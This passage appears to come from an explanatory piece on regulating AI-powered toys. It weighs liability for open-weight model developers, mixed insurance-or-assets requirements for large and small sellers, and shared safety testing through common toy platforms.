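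A law that covered every provider would reduce this switching, but lawmakers would have to decide how to treat open-weight models. If the law made their developers liable, some might stop publishing models, which would hurt everyone who uses them for other purposes. If it exempted those developers, careless toy makers would have a reason to download a model instead of renting one.

Insurance and retail rules, like a sales ban, avoid much of this problem because they apply to the toy itself. A toy maker that runs a downloaded model has no provider to share the cost of claims, so lawmakers could require it to carry more insurance.

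### Large brands and small sellers

A toy company with more than $20 million in assets would test the toy line in this example under ordinary strict liability, because it would have to pay for the whole accident. A small seller needs another reason to test, but one law could cover both. Shavell studied a rule that lets companies meet a required amount with any mix of insurance and their own assets. If the amount is $5 million, a large brand can rely on its assets while a small seller buys coverage. Lawmakers would have to stop large brands from selling their riskiest toys through subsidiaries that own almost nothing. They would also need marketplaces to check foreign sellers' insurance, since a seller that no court can reach has little reason to buy any.

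Testing costs are a bigger problem for small sellers. A company that sells a tenth as many toys might have a 1% chance of the same accident, which tests would cut to 0.2%. That saves $160,000 in expected harm, less than the $300,000 cost of testing. But if ten small brands use the same toy platform, with the same model, prompt and filter, they can share one test for $30,000 each. The platform could then be the cheapest avoider, and a shop could ask for its test report instead of ten separate ones, as long as no brand had changed the prompt.
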